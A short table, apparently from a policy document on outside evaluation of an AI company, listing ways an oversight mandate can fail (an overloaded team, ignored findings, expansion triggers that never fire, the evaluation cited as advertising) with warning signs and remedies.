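| The team is overloaded | Inquiries start late, and routine checks slip from one quarter to the next | Reserve staff, and no new tasks without new money |
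| Findings change nothing | The same recommendation appears in three reports running | A written answer from the board, then referral to the government |
| Expansion triggers never fire | Capabilities and permissions grow, but the mandate reads as it did at signing | An outside check, at each review, of whether any trigger should have fired |
| The company uses the mandate as advertising | It cites the evaluation without mentioning what the evaluators could not examine | A duty to repeat the exclusions whenever it cites the result |
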